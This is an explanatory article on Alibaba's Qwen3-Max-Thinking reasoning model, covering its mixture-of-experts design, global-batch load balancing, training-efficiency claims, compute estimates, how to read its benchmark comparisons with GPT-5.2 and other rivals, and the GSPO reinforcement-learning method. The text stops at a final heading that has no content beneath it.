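# Qwen3-Max-Thinking: Alibaba's January 2026 reasoning model and its comparison with GPT-5.2

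## Reasoning models, benchmarks and Alibaba's Qwen series

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a large language model that the Chinese technology group Alibaba released on January 26, 2026, as Song reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*. According to Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits*, its performance on 19 benchmarks is on par with that of three leading American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Judging that claim requires knowing something about how such models work and how their makers arrive at the scores.

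### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one (almost certainly "Paris"), adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

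Most of the adjustment to a model's parameters happens during pretraining. Developers run a very large amount of text through the network, have it predict each next token, and adjust the parameters to make the token that actually followed more likely. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained the Qwen3 family of April 2025. The team used about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. More than 30 trillion of them were general text, about 5 trillion leaned towards science, code and reasoning, and a final portion of hundreds of billions came from long documents. The team generated some of this material with older Qwen models, which it used to transcribe PDF files and to write synthetic textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code.

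A pretrained model continues text fluently but is not yet good at solving problems. For that, developers turn to reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Both the Qwen team and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek used a method by the name of group relative policy optimization, which grades each attempt against others at the same question. In the version that DeepSeek set out in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the "advantage" of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

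A_i = R_i − mean(R)

Suppose a model answers one mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. This requires a final answer that a program can check, but no written-out solution. The Qwen team collected only 3,995 problems with checkers for this stage, and over 170 training steps its largest Qwen3 model went from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

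A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, an ordinary chat model may answer 408 directly, while a reasoning model will first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two and perhaps check the sum. Developers call this "thinking", hence the name Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The original Qwen3 models could run with thinking on or off, so the two modes can be compared directly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the largest model scored 81.5 on AIME 2025 with thinking and 24.7 without. It scored 70.7 and 35.3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 92.7 and 89.2 on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests knowledge. On a test of following instructions, thinking added only 0.2 points. Written-out reasoning therefore helps with problems that have many steps, and much less with questions that depend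 mainly on whether the model knows the answer. It also takes more time and money, because every intermediate step consists of tokens. Qwen3 users could limit the reasoning by setting a "thinking budget". When the reasoning reached the chosen length, the software stopped it and inserted a sentence telling the model to answer with what it had. Larger budgets gave better scores.

Tool use lets a model draw on resources outside its own parameters. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of Python. Separate software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For example, a model might search for the results of yesterday's election or run code to add ten thousand numbers. Developers call a model an agent when it works through a long task by calling tools repeatedly.

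### Total and active parameters

A dense network uses all its parameters to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts network, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects only a few of them for each token.

The largest downloadable Qwen3 model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, is named for its 235 billion total parameters and the 22 billion that are active, meaning used for any given token. Its router selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, or about 6 percent. The active share of the whole model is higher, about 9 percent, because other components, such as the attention layers that relate each token to earlier ones, run for every token.

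A model's total parameters largely determine how much memory it occupies, while its active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes. The Qwen team found that its mixture-of-experts base models performed about as well as dense models with five times as many active parameters, after pretraining on the same data. This is why developers can afford to run models with a trillion parameters, and why total size is a poor guide to speed or cost.

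### The rival models

All the models in Alibaba's comparison had appeared within the preceding ten weeks. The first was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google announced on November 18, 2025, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025). Google also announced Deep Think, a mode that reasons at greater length, but held it back at first for safety testing.

Anthropic followed on November 24 with Claude Opus 4.5, which it presented mainly as a model for coding, agents and computer use. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, ranks it second of 148 models on the group's composite index at the time of its release. It has since fallen to a tie for 65th of 248, which suggests that the field moves quickly and that any claim of parity from January 2026 should be read as applying to that date.

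OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes three versions: Instant for quick everyday answers, Thinking for longer and more complex work, and Pro for hard questions where the user is willing to wait. Pro was usually a little ahead of Thinking in OpenAI's own results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, Pro scored 93.2 percent and Thinking 92.4. Alibaba compared its model with Thinking, so "on par with GPT-5.2" does not mean on par with Pro, the stronger version OpenAI was selling at the time.

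These three models have closed weights, so customers can use them through the maker's service but cannot download them. Alibaba's table also includes one model with open weights, DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) released on December 1 as its first model to build reasoning directly into tool use. Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reported that it has 685 billion parameters and a permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek spent the equivalent of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost on the later stages of training, and generated over 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts to train the model as an agent. In its paper, DeepSeek nonetheless argued that the gap between open and closed models was widening. It also released the weights of a second version, V3.2-Speciale, which reasoned at greater length. DeepSeek's hosted service for Speciale did not support tool calls and was due to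 end on December 15.

### What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Some benchmarks test competition mathematics and science, while others test how well a model repairs real software, follows instructions, searches the web or deals with simulated customers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions written by experts, matters a good deal for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

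Some of these sets are small. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one chance mistake lowers a model's score by 3.3 points. Testers reduce the effect of chance by averaging repeated runs. The Qwen team ran each AIME question 64 times, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives averages over five runs for most of its results.

Benchmarks can also mark answers wrongly. In one task from τ²-bench, a test with simulated customers, an airline passenger wants to change a basic economy booking, and the correct response is supposed to be a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 instead used a provision in the airline's policy that allowed cabin changes, upgrading the passenger first and then moving the flights. This was marked as a failure. OpenAI left the airline part of τ²-bench out of its GPT-5.2 results, citing the lower quality of its answer key, and added a short helpful instruction to the model's prompt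 for the telecom part. τ²-bench scores from different companies can therefore measure rather different things.

Most of the scores published with a model's release come from its maker, who chooses which benchmarks to report and knows best how to get good results from the model. Makers often publish competitors' scores too, either from their own tests or from the competitors' announcements. Outside testers such as Epoch AI and the firm Artificial Analysis have less of a stake and put many companies' models through the same procedure. Every score also depends partly on the computing setup used for the test. When Anthropic reduced failures in the computer environment that hosts Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, the same Gemini 3 Pro model scored 56.7 percent, up from the 54.2 percent Google had reported.

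Test settings, especially access to tools, usually affect scores more than any of this. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 34.5 percent on HLE without tools and 45.5 percent with web search and Python. That 11-point difference is larger than the usual gap between leading models, so scores with tools should not be compared with scores without them. The choice of questions can also differ. DeepSeek, for instance, reported HLE results only for the text-only questions.

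Another setting, reasoning effort, governs how long a model may work before it answers, and makers tend to raise it for published tests. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at the highest level available in its API, in a research environment, and warned that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Anthropic allowed Opus 4.5 up to 64,000 tokens of thinking on most tests. On HLE without tools, Gemini 3 scored 37.5 percent, and 41.0 percent with Google's Deep Think mode. Users who keep the default settings, or who don't want to pay for the longest reasoning, may get weaker results than the published ones.

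Benchmark scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60 percent of the time, with each attempt independent of the others. If it makes three attempts and the tester accepts any correct one, the success rate is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. If at least two of the three must be correct, it is about 65 percent. The model itself is the same in both cases. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 beat every human candidate ever to take the company's two-hour hiring test for engineers, but according to a footnote, the system made several attempts and selected among them. This is a legitimate way to use a model, and Alibaba's extra-computation mode belongs to the same broad family of methods. However, it uses more computation than a single answer, so a fair comparison requires testing other models under similar conditions.

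### The Qwen team and the Max line

Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing business, introduced its language models in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen, soon shortened to Qwen. It first offered them as a test version to business customers in China, according to *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New AI Model to Support Enterprises' Intelligence Transformation*, a company announcement that the Australian news agency AAP carried.

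The family became known abroad mainly through models that anyone could download. The Qwen team lists these releases as Qwen1.5 in February 2024, Qwen2 that June, Qwen2.5 that September and Qwen3 on April 29, 2025. Qwen3 came in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a modest computer, to 235 billion, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. In the summer of 2025 the team began releasing the two modes as separate models, "Instruct" for direct answers and "Thinking" for reasoning. Song reported that by January 2026 developers had downloaded Qwen models over a billion times and built more than 200,000 derivatives of them, which put Qwen ahead of Meta's Llama as the world's most popular open family.

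Alibaba took a different commercial approach with its Max models. It released Qwen2.5-Max on January 28, 2025, the eve of the Chinese New Year, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model had drawn wide attention. Alibaba said the new model outperformed DeepSeek-V3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 2.5-Max AI model, saying it outperforms DeepSeek-V3* (2025). A week later, Alibaba (2025) described it as a "proprietary" mixture-of-experts model, pretrained on over 20 trillion tokens and further trained on human examples and preferences. It ranked seventh overall and first in mathematics and coding on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote.

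Customers could use Qwen2.5-Max only through the Qwen Chat website or Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for developers. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, dates the Max line from this release and reports that, from then until August 2026, Alibaba sold its most capable models as a service and gave away the weights of smaller ones. When a Max model is available only as a service, outsiders checking Alibaba's claims can test its answers, but they cannot inspect its weights, count its active parameters or run it on their own machines.

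## September 2025: a base model with a trillion parameters

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba first released as Qwen3-Max-Preview on September 5, 2025. The preview had more than one trillion parameters, over four times as many as Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest of the open Qwen3 models released in April 2025. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, people could use the preview through Qwen Chat, Alibaba Cloud's API or the reseller OpenRouter, but could not download it. It was not a reasoning model, but when asked about this, Binyuan Hui, a research scientist on the Qwen team, said reasoning was "on the way".

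In Alibaba's own tests, the preview beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and general usefulness. Alibaba also said the preview beat the July 2025 update of Qwen3-235B-A22B and invented fewer facts, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet*. The preview could not process images.

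The official Qwen3-Max followed on September 24. Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3-Max: Just Scale it*, reported a score of 69.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. On Tau2-Bench (τ²-bench), the simulated-customer test, it reported 74.8, ahead of Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The post also previewed a reasoning version, still in training, with perfect scores in two mathematics competitions.

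Alibaba's third headline result was the preview's third place on the Text Arena, the public voting site formerly known as Chatbot Arena. The site lets models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from mid-October 2025, the preview still ranked third, but nine models ranked above it, four sharing first place and five sharing second. The preview had 1,434 points and the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 1,451, a small gap at which voters would prefer the leader's answer about 52 times in 100. The official version, which Alibaba described as an improvement in coding and agent work, ranked tenth. It shared that place with GPT-5-Chat, the OpenAI model that Alibaba had said the preview surpassed. The Decoder described GPT-5-Chat as GPT-5 with reasoning set to low, and GPT-5 with high reasoning ranked second.

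Other evidence also places Qwen3-Max a little behind the leaders. In Alibaba's own tests, it generally fell short of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, an article in The Batch. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max*, a page of independent measurements, ranks it 13th of 139 models at its release.

Epoch's page also lists scores for a much smaller Alibaba model, the July 2025 reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B. On Epoch's composite index, Qwen3-Max scored 142 and the smaller model 143. Qwen3-Max did better on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, with 49 percent against 40. It did worse on problems that take several steps, scoring 73 percent against 87 on practice questions for the AIME mathematics competition, and 73 against 80 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The models differ in more than size and reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect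 of either, but it fits the results of the original Qwen3 models, which gained far more from thinking on such problems than on questions of knowledge. Qwen3-Max had no reasoning training, so it had plenty of room to improve on multi-step problems.

### What Alibaba disclosed about the design

Alibaba Cloud said the base model has over one trillion parameters, uses a mixture-of-experts design, and was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. The open Qwen3 models of April 2025 were smaller but were pretrained on the same number of tokens. Alibaba had reported a lower count, over 20 trillion, for Qwen2.5-Max.

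Alibaba Cloud wrote that Qwen3-Max follows the architecture of the Qwen3 series. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a design with many small experts instead of a few large ones. Unlike the earlier Qwen2.5 mixture-of-experts models, it has no shared experts (experts that process every token). Qwen3-235B-A22B and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both use 8 of 128 experts for each token. Qwen3-Max may do the same, but Alibaba has not said so.

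The only training technique that Alibaba Cloud named as part of the architecture was a "global-batch load balancing loss", which addresses the uneven use of experts, a common problem in mixture-of-experts models. If the router happens to send more tokens to a few experts early in training, those experts improve faster and receive still more tokens. Eventually they process most of the tokens, and the parameters in the other experts are largely wasted. Imbalance also slows training, because developers usually put different experts on different chips and the whole system has to wait for the busiest one.

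### How the load-balancing loss works

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which mainly measures how badly the model predicts the next token. To keep the experts balanced, developers add a penalty to it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, a paper from the Qwen team and two universities that appeared at the ACL 2025 conference, define the penalty as:

LBL = N × Σ f_i p_i

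The sum runs over all N experts, where f_i is the share of tokens the router sends to expert i and p_i is the average probability the router assigns to that expert.

In a layer with four experts, where each token uses one, the penalty is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1 if every expert receives a quarter of the tokens and an average probability of 0.25. If the first expert instead receives 70 percent of the tokens and the others 10 percent each, with matching probabilities, the penalty rises to 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. Training cannot adjust f_i directly, because it is a count, but it can adjust p_i. The larger an expert's share of the tokens, the harder the penalty pushes its probability down.

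The result depends on which tokens are counted. One training step covers a global batch of hundreds of text sequences, but each group of chips handles only a few at a time, called a micro-batch. Most open-source training software calculated the penalty for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Developers often fill a micro-batch with text from a single domain, such as computer code. The penalty then pushes the router to spread the code evenly over all the experts, which makes it hard for any of them to specialise in code.

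Suppose that, in the layer with four experts, the router sends all code to experts 1 and 2 and all literature to experts 3 and 4, split evenly within each pair. One micro-batch contains only code and another only literature. In the code micro-batch, the experts' shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the penalty is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. The penalty for the literature micro-batch is also 2, so the average is 2. Together, however, the two micro-batches give each expert a quarter of the tokens, and the penalty is 1, the value for perfect balance. Balancing over the global batch therefore allows experts to specialize, as long as the training text as a whole keeps all of them in use.

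The change adds little overhead. The groups of chips share their values of f_i, one number per expert, and each group uses the shared values in its own calculation. If there are too few chips to process the global batch at once, the software adds up the counts over several rounds.

Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with both kinds of balancing and tested them on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. They also measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Each cell below gives the result for balancing over a few sequences, then the result for balancing over many.

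| Total / active parameters | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8k | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion / 0.6 billion | 4 → 512 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 | 8.17 → 8.04 |
| 15 billion / 2.5 billion | 16 → 512 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 | 5.78 → 5.60 |
| 43 billion / 6.6 billion | 8 → 128 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 5.86 → 5.78 |

The gains on these measures are modest but consistent, and most of them appear by the time the router balances over 128 sequences. For comparison, the researchers let the smallest model use six experts per token instead of four. This increased the computation in the active experts by half but helped less than balancing over 8 sequences instead of 2.

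A global batch contains more tokens than a micro-batch, as well as more varied ones, and the larger sample alone might make the load estimates more reliable. To separate the two effects, the team calculated the loads from a random sample of the global batch with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. The smallest model then reached a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 from full global balancing and well below the 8.167 from micro-batch balancing. So the variety of the text accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

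The experts also specialised more with global balancing. Many received over 20 percent of the mathematics tokens, whereas with micro-batch balancing no expert in the layers the team plotted received more than 15 percent of the tokens in any domain. Chinese legal, literary and conversational texts activated many of the same experts, while code activated almost entirely different ones.

Global balancing works better when used from the start, because routing patterns form early in training. A model switched to it after 10 percent of its training improved, but gained only about half the benefit of using it throughout. Global balancing also made each training step of the largest model take 5.8 percent longer, mainly because individual micro-batches became less even. Adding back a very weak micro-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent, with little loss of quality.

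Alibaba has not published a comparison at the larger scale, so it is unknown whether the gains are as large in Qwen3-Max. The biggest model in the study had less than a twentieth of its parameters, and the longest training run covered 400 billion tokens, about one ninetieth of Qwen3-Max's 36 trillion. The idea has spread beyond the Qwen team. *Function Over Form* (2026), a paper on a different way of balancing experts, uses the global-batch loss as one of its standard baselines.

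### Stability and the use of hardware

In large training runs the loss sometimes jumps, and engineers may have to return to an earlier saved version of the model or change the data before continuing. Alibaba Cloud also said that Qwen3-Max had no such jumps and needed neither remedy, which it credited to the model's mixture-of-experts design.

Alibaba Cloud also reported a 30 percent relative increase over Qwen2.5-Max in model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that goes into the model's own calculations. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for each other. The company did not give either model's actual figure, but a rise from 30 to 39 percent, for example, would match the claim. On the same chips, a 30 percent increase would cut the time needed for a given amount of computation by about 23 percent.

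Alibaba attributes the gain to PAI-FlashMoE, a system for pipeline parallelism. A model with a trillion parameters is far too large for one chip, so engineers divide its layers into stages and put each stage on different chips. Text passes through the stages in order, so later stages have nothing to do at the start of a batch, and earlier ones run out of work as it ends. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles. According to *Efficient Long Context Fine-tuning with Chunk Flow* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Alibaba, a standard schedule with four stages and four sequences of equal length leaves the chips idle 43 percent of the time. In the paper's example with four sequences of unequal length, the figure rises to 57 percent. Larger batches and better schedules reduce the idle time, but Alibaba's post does not explain how PAI-FlashMoE's schedule works.

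Hardware failures also waste training time. One faulty chip can stop a run that uses thousands, and the team then has to find the fault, restart and repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, or saved copy. Alibaba Cloud said that its SanityCheck and EasyCheckpoint tools, along with changes to scheduling, cut this lost time to one fifth of the Qwen2.5-Max level. It again gave no absolute figure. The saving would be about 8 percent of training time if failures had taken up 10 percent of Qwen2.5-Max's, but only 1.6 percent if they had taken up 2 percent.

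### Training on a million tokens

Long texts cause particular trouble in training, mostly because they are rare. Yuan and colleagues examined a public set of chatbot conversations in which more than 90 percent were shorter than 1,000 tokens and the longest ran to about 303,000. A system set up for the longest text needs enough chips to hold that text in memory, and it then uses the same setup for the short ones. In one of their tests, spreading the work over 16 chips instead of 4 made training on the shorter texts about 65 percent slower.

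ChunkFlow, the method the paper introduces, makes the pieces of work roughly equal by packing short texts together into chunks of a fixed size and cutting long texts into several chunks. Long texts can be cut because each token in a language model depends only on the tokens before it, so the system can process the first chunk, store the intermediate values that later chunks will need, and move on to the second.

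Training then works backwards through the text to calculate how each parameter should change, which normally requires keeping a large amount of temporary data for every chunk. In its simplest setting, ChunkFlow keeps that data for one chunk at a time and recalculates the rest when needed, which takes some extra computation but saves a lot of memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained in chunks of 2,000 tokens, raising the maximum text length from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens increased peak memory only from 41.6 to 45.6 gibibytes. The result of the training step is mathematically the same as without chunks.

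The paper reports speeds up to 4.53 times those of Megatron-LM, a widely used training system. For Qwen3-Max, Alibaba Cloud reported a threefold gain over a different baseline, context parallelism, in which several chips share a single long text. The paper tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, on dense models of up to 72 billion parameters and texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Qwen3-Max is a much larger mixture-of-experts model, and Alibaba said ChunkFlow let it train on texts of up to one million tokens. Yuan and colleagues had expected the method to work in such settings, but Alibaba has not published the experiment behind the threefold figure.

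Alibaba offered customers about a quarter of the million-token length it had trained the model for. The preview's context window, the total amount of text it could handle at once, was 262,144 tokens, usually written as 256K. Within that limit, it accepted up to 258,048 tokens of input and wrote up to 32,768. The official version kept the window at about the same size and doubled the maximum output to 65,536.

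Alibaba had done the opposite with the open Qwen3 models, pretraining them on sequences of up to 32,768 tokens and then using mathematical adjustments to extend the usable length fourfold. It did not explain why Qwen3-Max has a shorter window than the length it was trained on. One plausible reason is cost, since long inputs take up a lot of memory for every user. Another is that models tend to be less reliable near the limit of their training length. Training on long inputs did not give Qwen3-Max an obvious lead in reading long texts. On Fiction.liveBench, which asks questions about long stories, Epoch AI lists it at 67 percent, against 75 percent for the July reasoning version of Qwen3-235B-A22B.

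### What is missing, and a rough estimate of the computation

The most important missing number is the active parameter count, because without it outsiders cannot say much about what the model costs Alibaba to run. Alibaba has also not disclosed the exact total number of parameters, the number of layers and experts, the chips it used, or how long training took. It disclosed only the quantity of training data, 36 trillion tokens, which could be the same collection the team used for the open Qwen3 models, a revised version of it, or something largely new.

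A common rule of thumb nevertheless gives a range for the computation in pretraining:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of additions and multiplications each active parameter takes part in per training token. About two occur when the model processes the token, and about four more when training works backwards to calculate the adjustments. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose parameter and token counts are public, the rule gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI lists the same figure for that model.

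The share of Qwen3-Max's parameters that are active has to be estimated from other Alibaba models. According to NVIDIA, the later Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion, or about 4 percent, are active. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, 9.4 percent are active. The table applies both percentages to a model with exactly one trillion parameters. It is an illustration, since the true share could lie outside this range.

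| Assumed active share | Active parameters | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent, as in Qwen3.8-Max | 40 billion | about 0.9 × 10^25 |
| 9.4 percent, as in Qwen3-235B-A22B | 94 billion | about 2 × 10^25 |

Epoch's own estimate for Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which it labels "Speculative". By the same rule, that would imply about 69 billion active parameters, or 7 percent of the total. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed about 2.2 × 10^26 operations for the same text, 10 to 25 times the figures in the table.

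Even the low estimate is about twice the 4.2 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI lists for DeepSeek-V3.2. The high estimate is close to the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch estimates for the original GPT-4 of 2023, and less than a third of its speculative figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25. By these estimates, Qwen3-Max's training run was large for a Chinese developer but well short of the largest American ones. The range also includes 10^25 operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, so an outsider who knows only the total size and the token count cannot tell whether the base model exceeds that threshold.

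The rule leaves out the extra computation that attention requires on very long texts, which could be noticeable at a million tokens, and any failed or experimental runs. It also covers only pretraining, so it excludes the reinforcement learning that Alibaba was still carrying out on the reasoning version.

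## November 2025 to January 2026: reinforcement learning, preview and release

In September 2025, four months before the finished model's release, Alibaba Cloud reported that the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max had scored 100 percent on two American mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). The model was "still under active training". For these tests, it could write and run programs in a code interpreter, and it used parallel computation, making several attempts at a problem and combining them into one answer. Alibaba did not say how many attempts it allowed or how it combined them. Digital Watch's *Qwen3-Max-Thinking hits perfect scores as Alibaba raises the bar on AI reasoning* described the result as matching OpenAI's top model.

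### What sixty correct answers can show

HMMT, like AIME, has 30 problems, according to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from the Qwen team (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Two perfect scores mean 60 correct answers. A system that solves 95 percent of such problems would get all 60 right about 5 percent of the time (0.95^60), and one that solves 97 percent would do so about 16 percent of the time. The result rules out a mediocre system but can't distinguish a very good one from a nearly infallible one. Both contests took place in February 2025, so the problems and answers had been public for months, and Alibaba did not say in its post whether it had kept them out of the training data.

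The code interpreter and the repeated attempts make the scores even harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* explains that every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. So a short program can sometimes find the answer by trying every possibility, and it is easy to pick the most common answer from several attempts.

*OPV* (2025), a paper about checking long solutions, gives an idea of how much repeated attempts can raise a score. On AIME 2025, the July 2025 reasoning version of the much smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 95.4 percent with a single attempt. A majority vote among eight attempts raised this to 96.7 percent, or 29 of the 30 problems. At least one of the eight attempts was right on every problem, so a perfect method of choosing among them would have scored 100 percent too. Using the paper's own checking model to choose gave 98.3 percent. Alibaba's perfect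 scores are therefore weak evidence that the trillion-parameter model reasoned better than the smaller one.

### The preview of November 3

Alibaba first released the reasoning model to the public as a preview on November 3, 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Thinking (Preview)*. The preview was a checkpoint from before training ended. Alibaba offered it in Qwen Chat and through its API, where developers had to turn on thinking with a setting. It handled only text, and its weights were closed.

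*The Tongyi Weekly* (2025), the newsletter of Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba institute behind Qwen, repeated the 100 percent scores, again achieved with tools and extra computation. Without that help, the preview available in Qwen Chat in November did noticeably worse. *Qwen3 Max Thinking (Preview)*, a page of independent scores from Opper, a company that resells access to models, lists 82 percent on AIME 2025 (about 25 of the 30 problems), 78 percent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 13 percent on HLE.

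### Learning from answers the model has already outgrown

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-scoring answers more likely, so it needs many answers to compare. In experiments by Zheng, Lin and colleagues, each update used 1,024 answers, 16 for each of 64 mathematics problems.

Generating answers takes most of the time, because extra chips can't do much to speed up a single long answer. Developers therefore generate a large batch of answers at once, split it into smaller groups, and update the model after each group. By the second group, the model has changed slightly, so that group's answers come from an older version of it. Researchers call training on such answers off-policy training.

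To correct for the mismatch, developers compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text. If the old version gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the new one gives it 0.22, the importance ratio is 0.22 / 0.20 = 1.1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method the Qwen team used for the first Qwen3 models, calculates this ratio separately for each token. It then applies clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its ratio has moved too far in the direction training was pushing it.

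In July 2025 the team argued in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that ratios for single tokens were unsuitable because a ratio based on one sampled token gives too little information about the whole range of tokens the model might have chosen. Such a ratio, they wrote, mostly adds noise, which builds up over long answers. Some of the team's training runs collapsed, and often the team could not rescue them even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings.

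Mixture-of-experts models made the problem worse. After each update of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the router changed about 10 percent of the experts it chose for the same answer. A token's probability could then jump just because different experts had processed it. The team's earlier remedy, Routing Replay, recorded which experts the old version had used and made the new version use them again. This worked, but it took extra memory and communication between chips, and could limit what the model was able to learn.

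### Group Sequence Policy Optimization

The team's new method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), uses one ratio for each complete answer. For answer i, the ratio is:

s_i = (P_new(answer i) / P_old(answer i))^(1 / length of answer i)

P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and old versions of the model assign to the whole answer, and the length is in tokens. The exponent makes s_i the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without this length normalisation, a few unusual tokens could make the ratio vary widely, and long answers would need different limits from short ones.

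GSPO keeps the advantage from GRPO, here with a division by the standard deviation:

A_i = (reward_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

Training then tries to increase the average, over the group, of:

min(s_i × A_i, clip(s_i) × A_i)

Here clip(s_i) is the ratio limited to a fixed range. In its experiments, the team used a range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, far narrower than the 0.8 to 1.27 it used for GRPO, because an average over thousands of tokens varies much less than the ratio for one token.

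Suppose the model has written four answers to a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and two are right. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Earlier updates on other answers from the same batch have already changed the model a little. The ratios in the table are invented.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Ratio s | Probability of the whole answer, compared with before | Effect of this update |
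|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 1.0002 | about 7 times | Makes it more likely |
| B | 1 | +1 | 1.0006 | about 400 times | None, because s is above 1.0004 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.9999 | about 0.37 times | Makes it less likely |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0.9995 | about 0.007 times | None, because s is below 0.9997 |

Only A and C affect the update. The model has already moved a long way towards B and away from D, and clipping keeps old answers from pushing it further. The limits apply only to changes in the direction the update is pushing. If a wrong answer had become more likely, with a ratio of 1.0006, the update would still lower its probability.

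GSPO is also less sensitive to changes in routing. Suppose one of the 10,000 tokens in answer C is routed to different experts, and its probability doubles as a result. In GRPO, that token would then count twice as much as its neighbours, even though the answer is wrong. In GSPO, the ratio for the whole answer would change only by a factor of 2^(1/10,000), or about 1.00007, and all its tokens would still have equal weight. The team reported that GSPO trained the 30-billion-parameter model stably without Routing Replay and scored better than GRPO with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The team took this as a sign that much of the training signal in GRPO was noise.

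### Did Alibaba use it for Qwen3-Max-Thinking?

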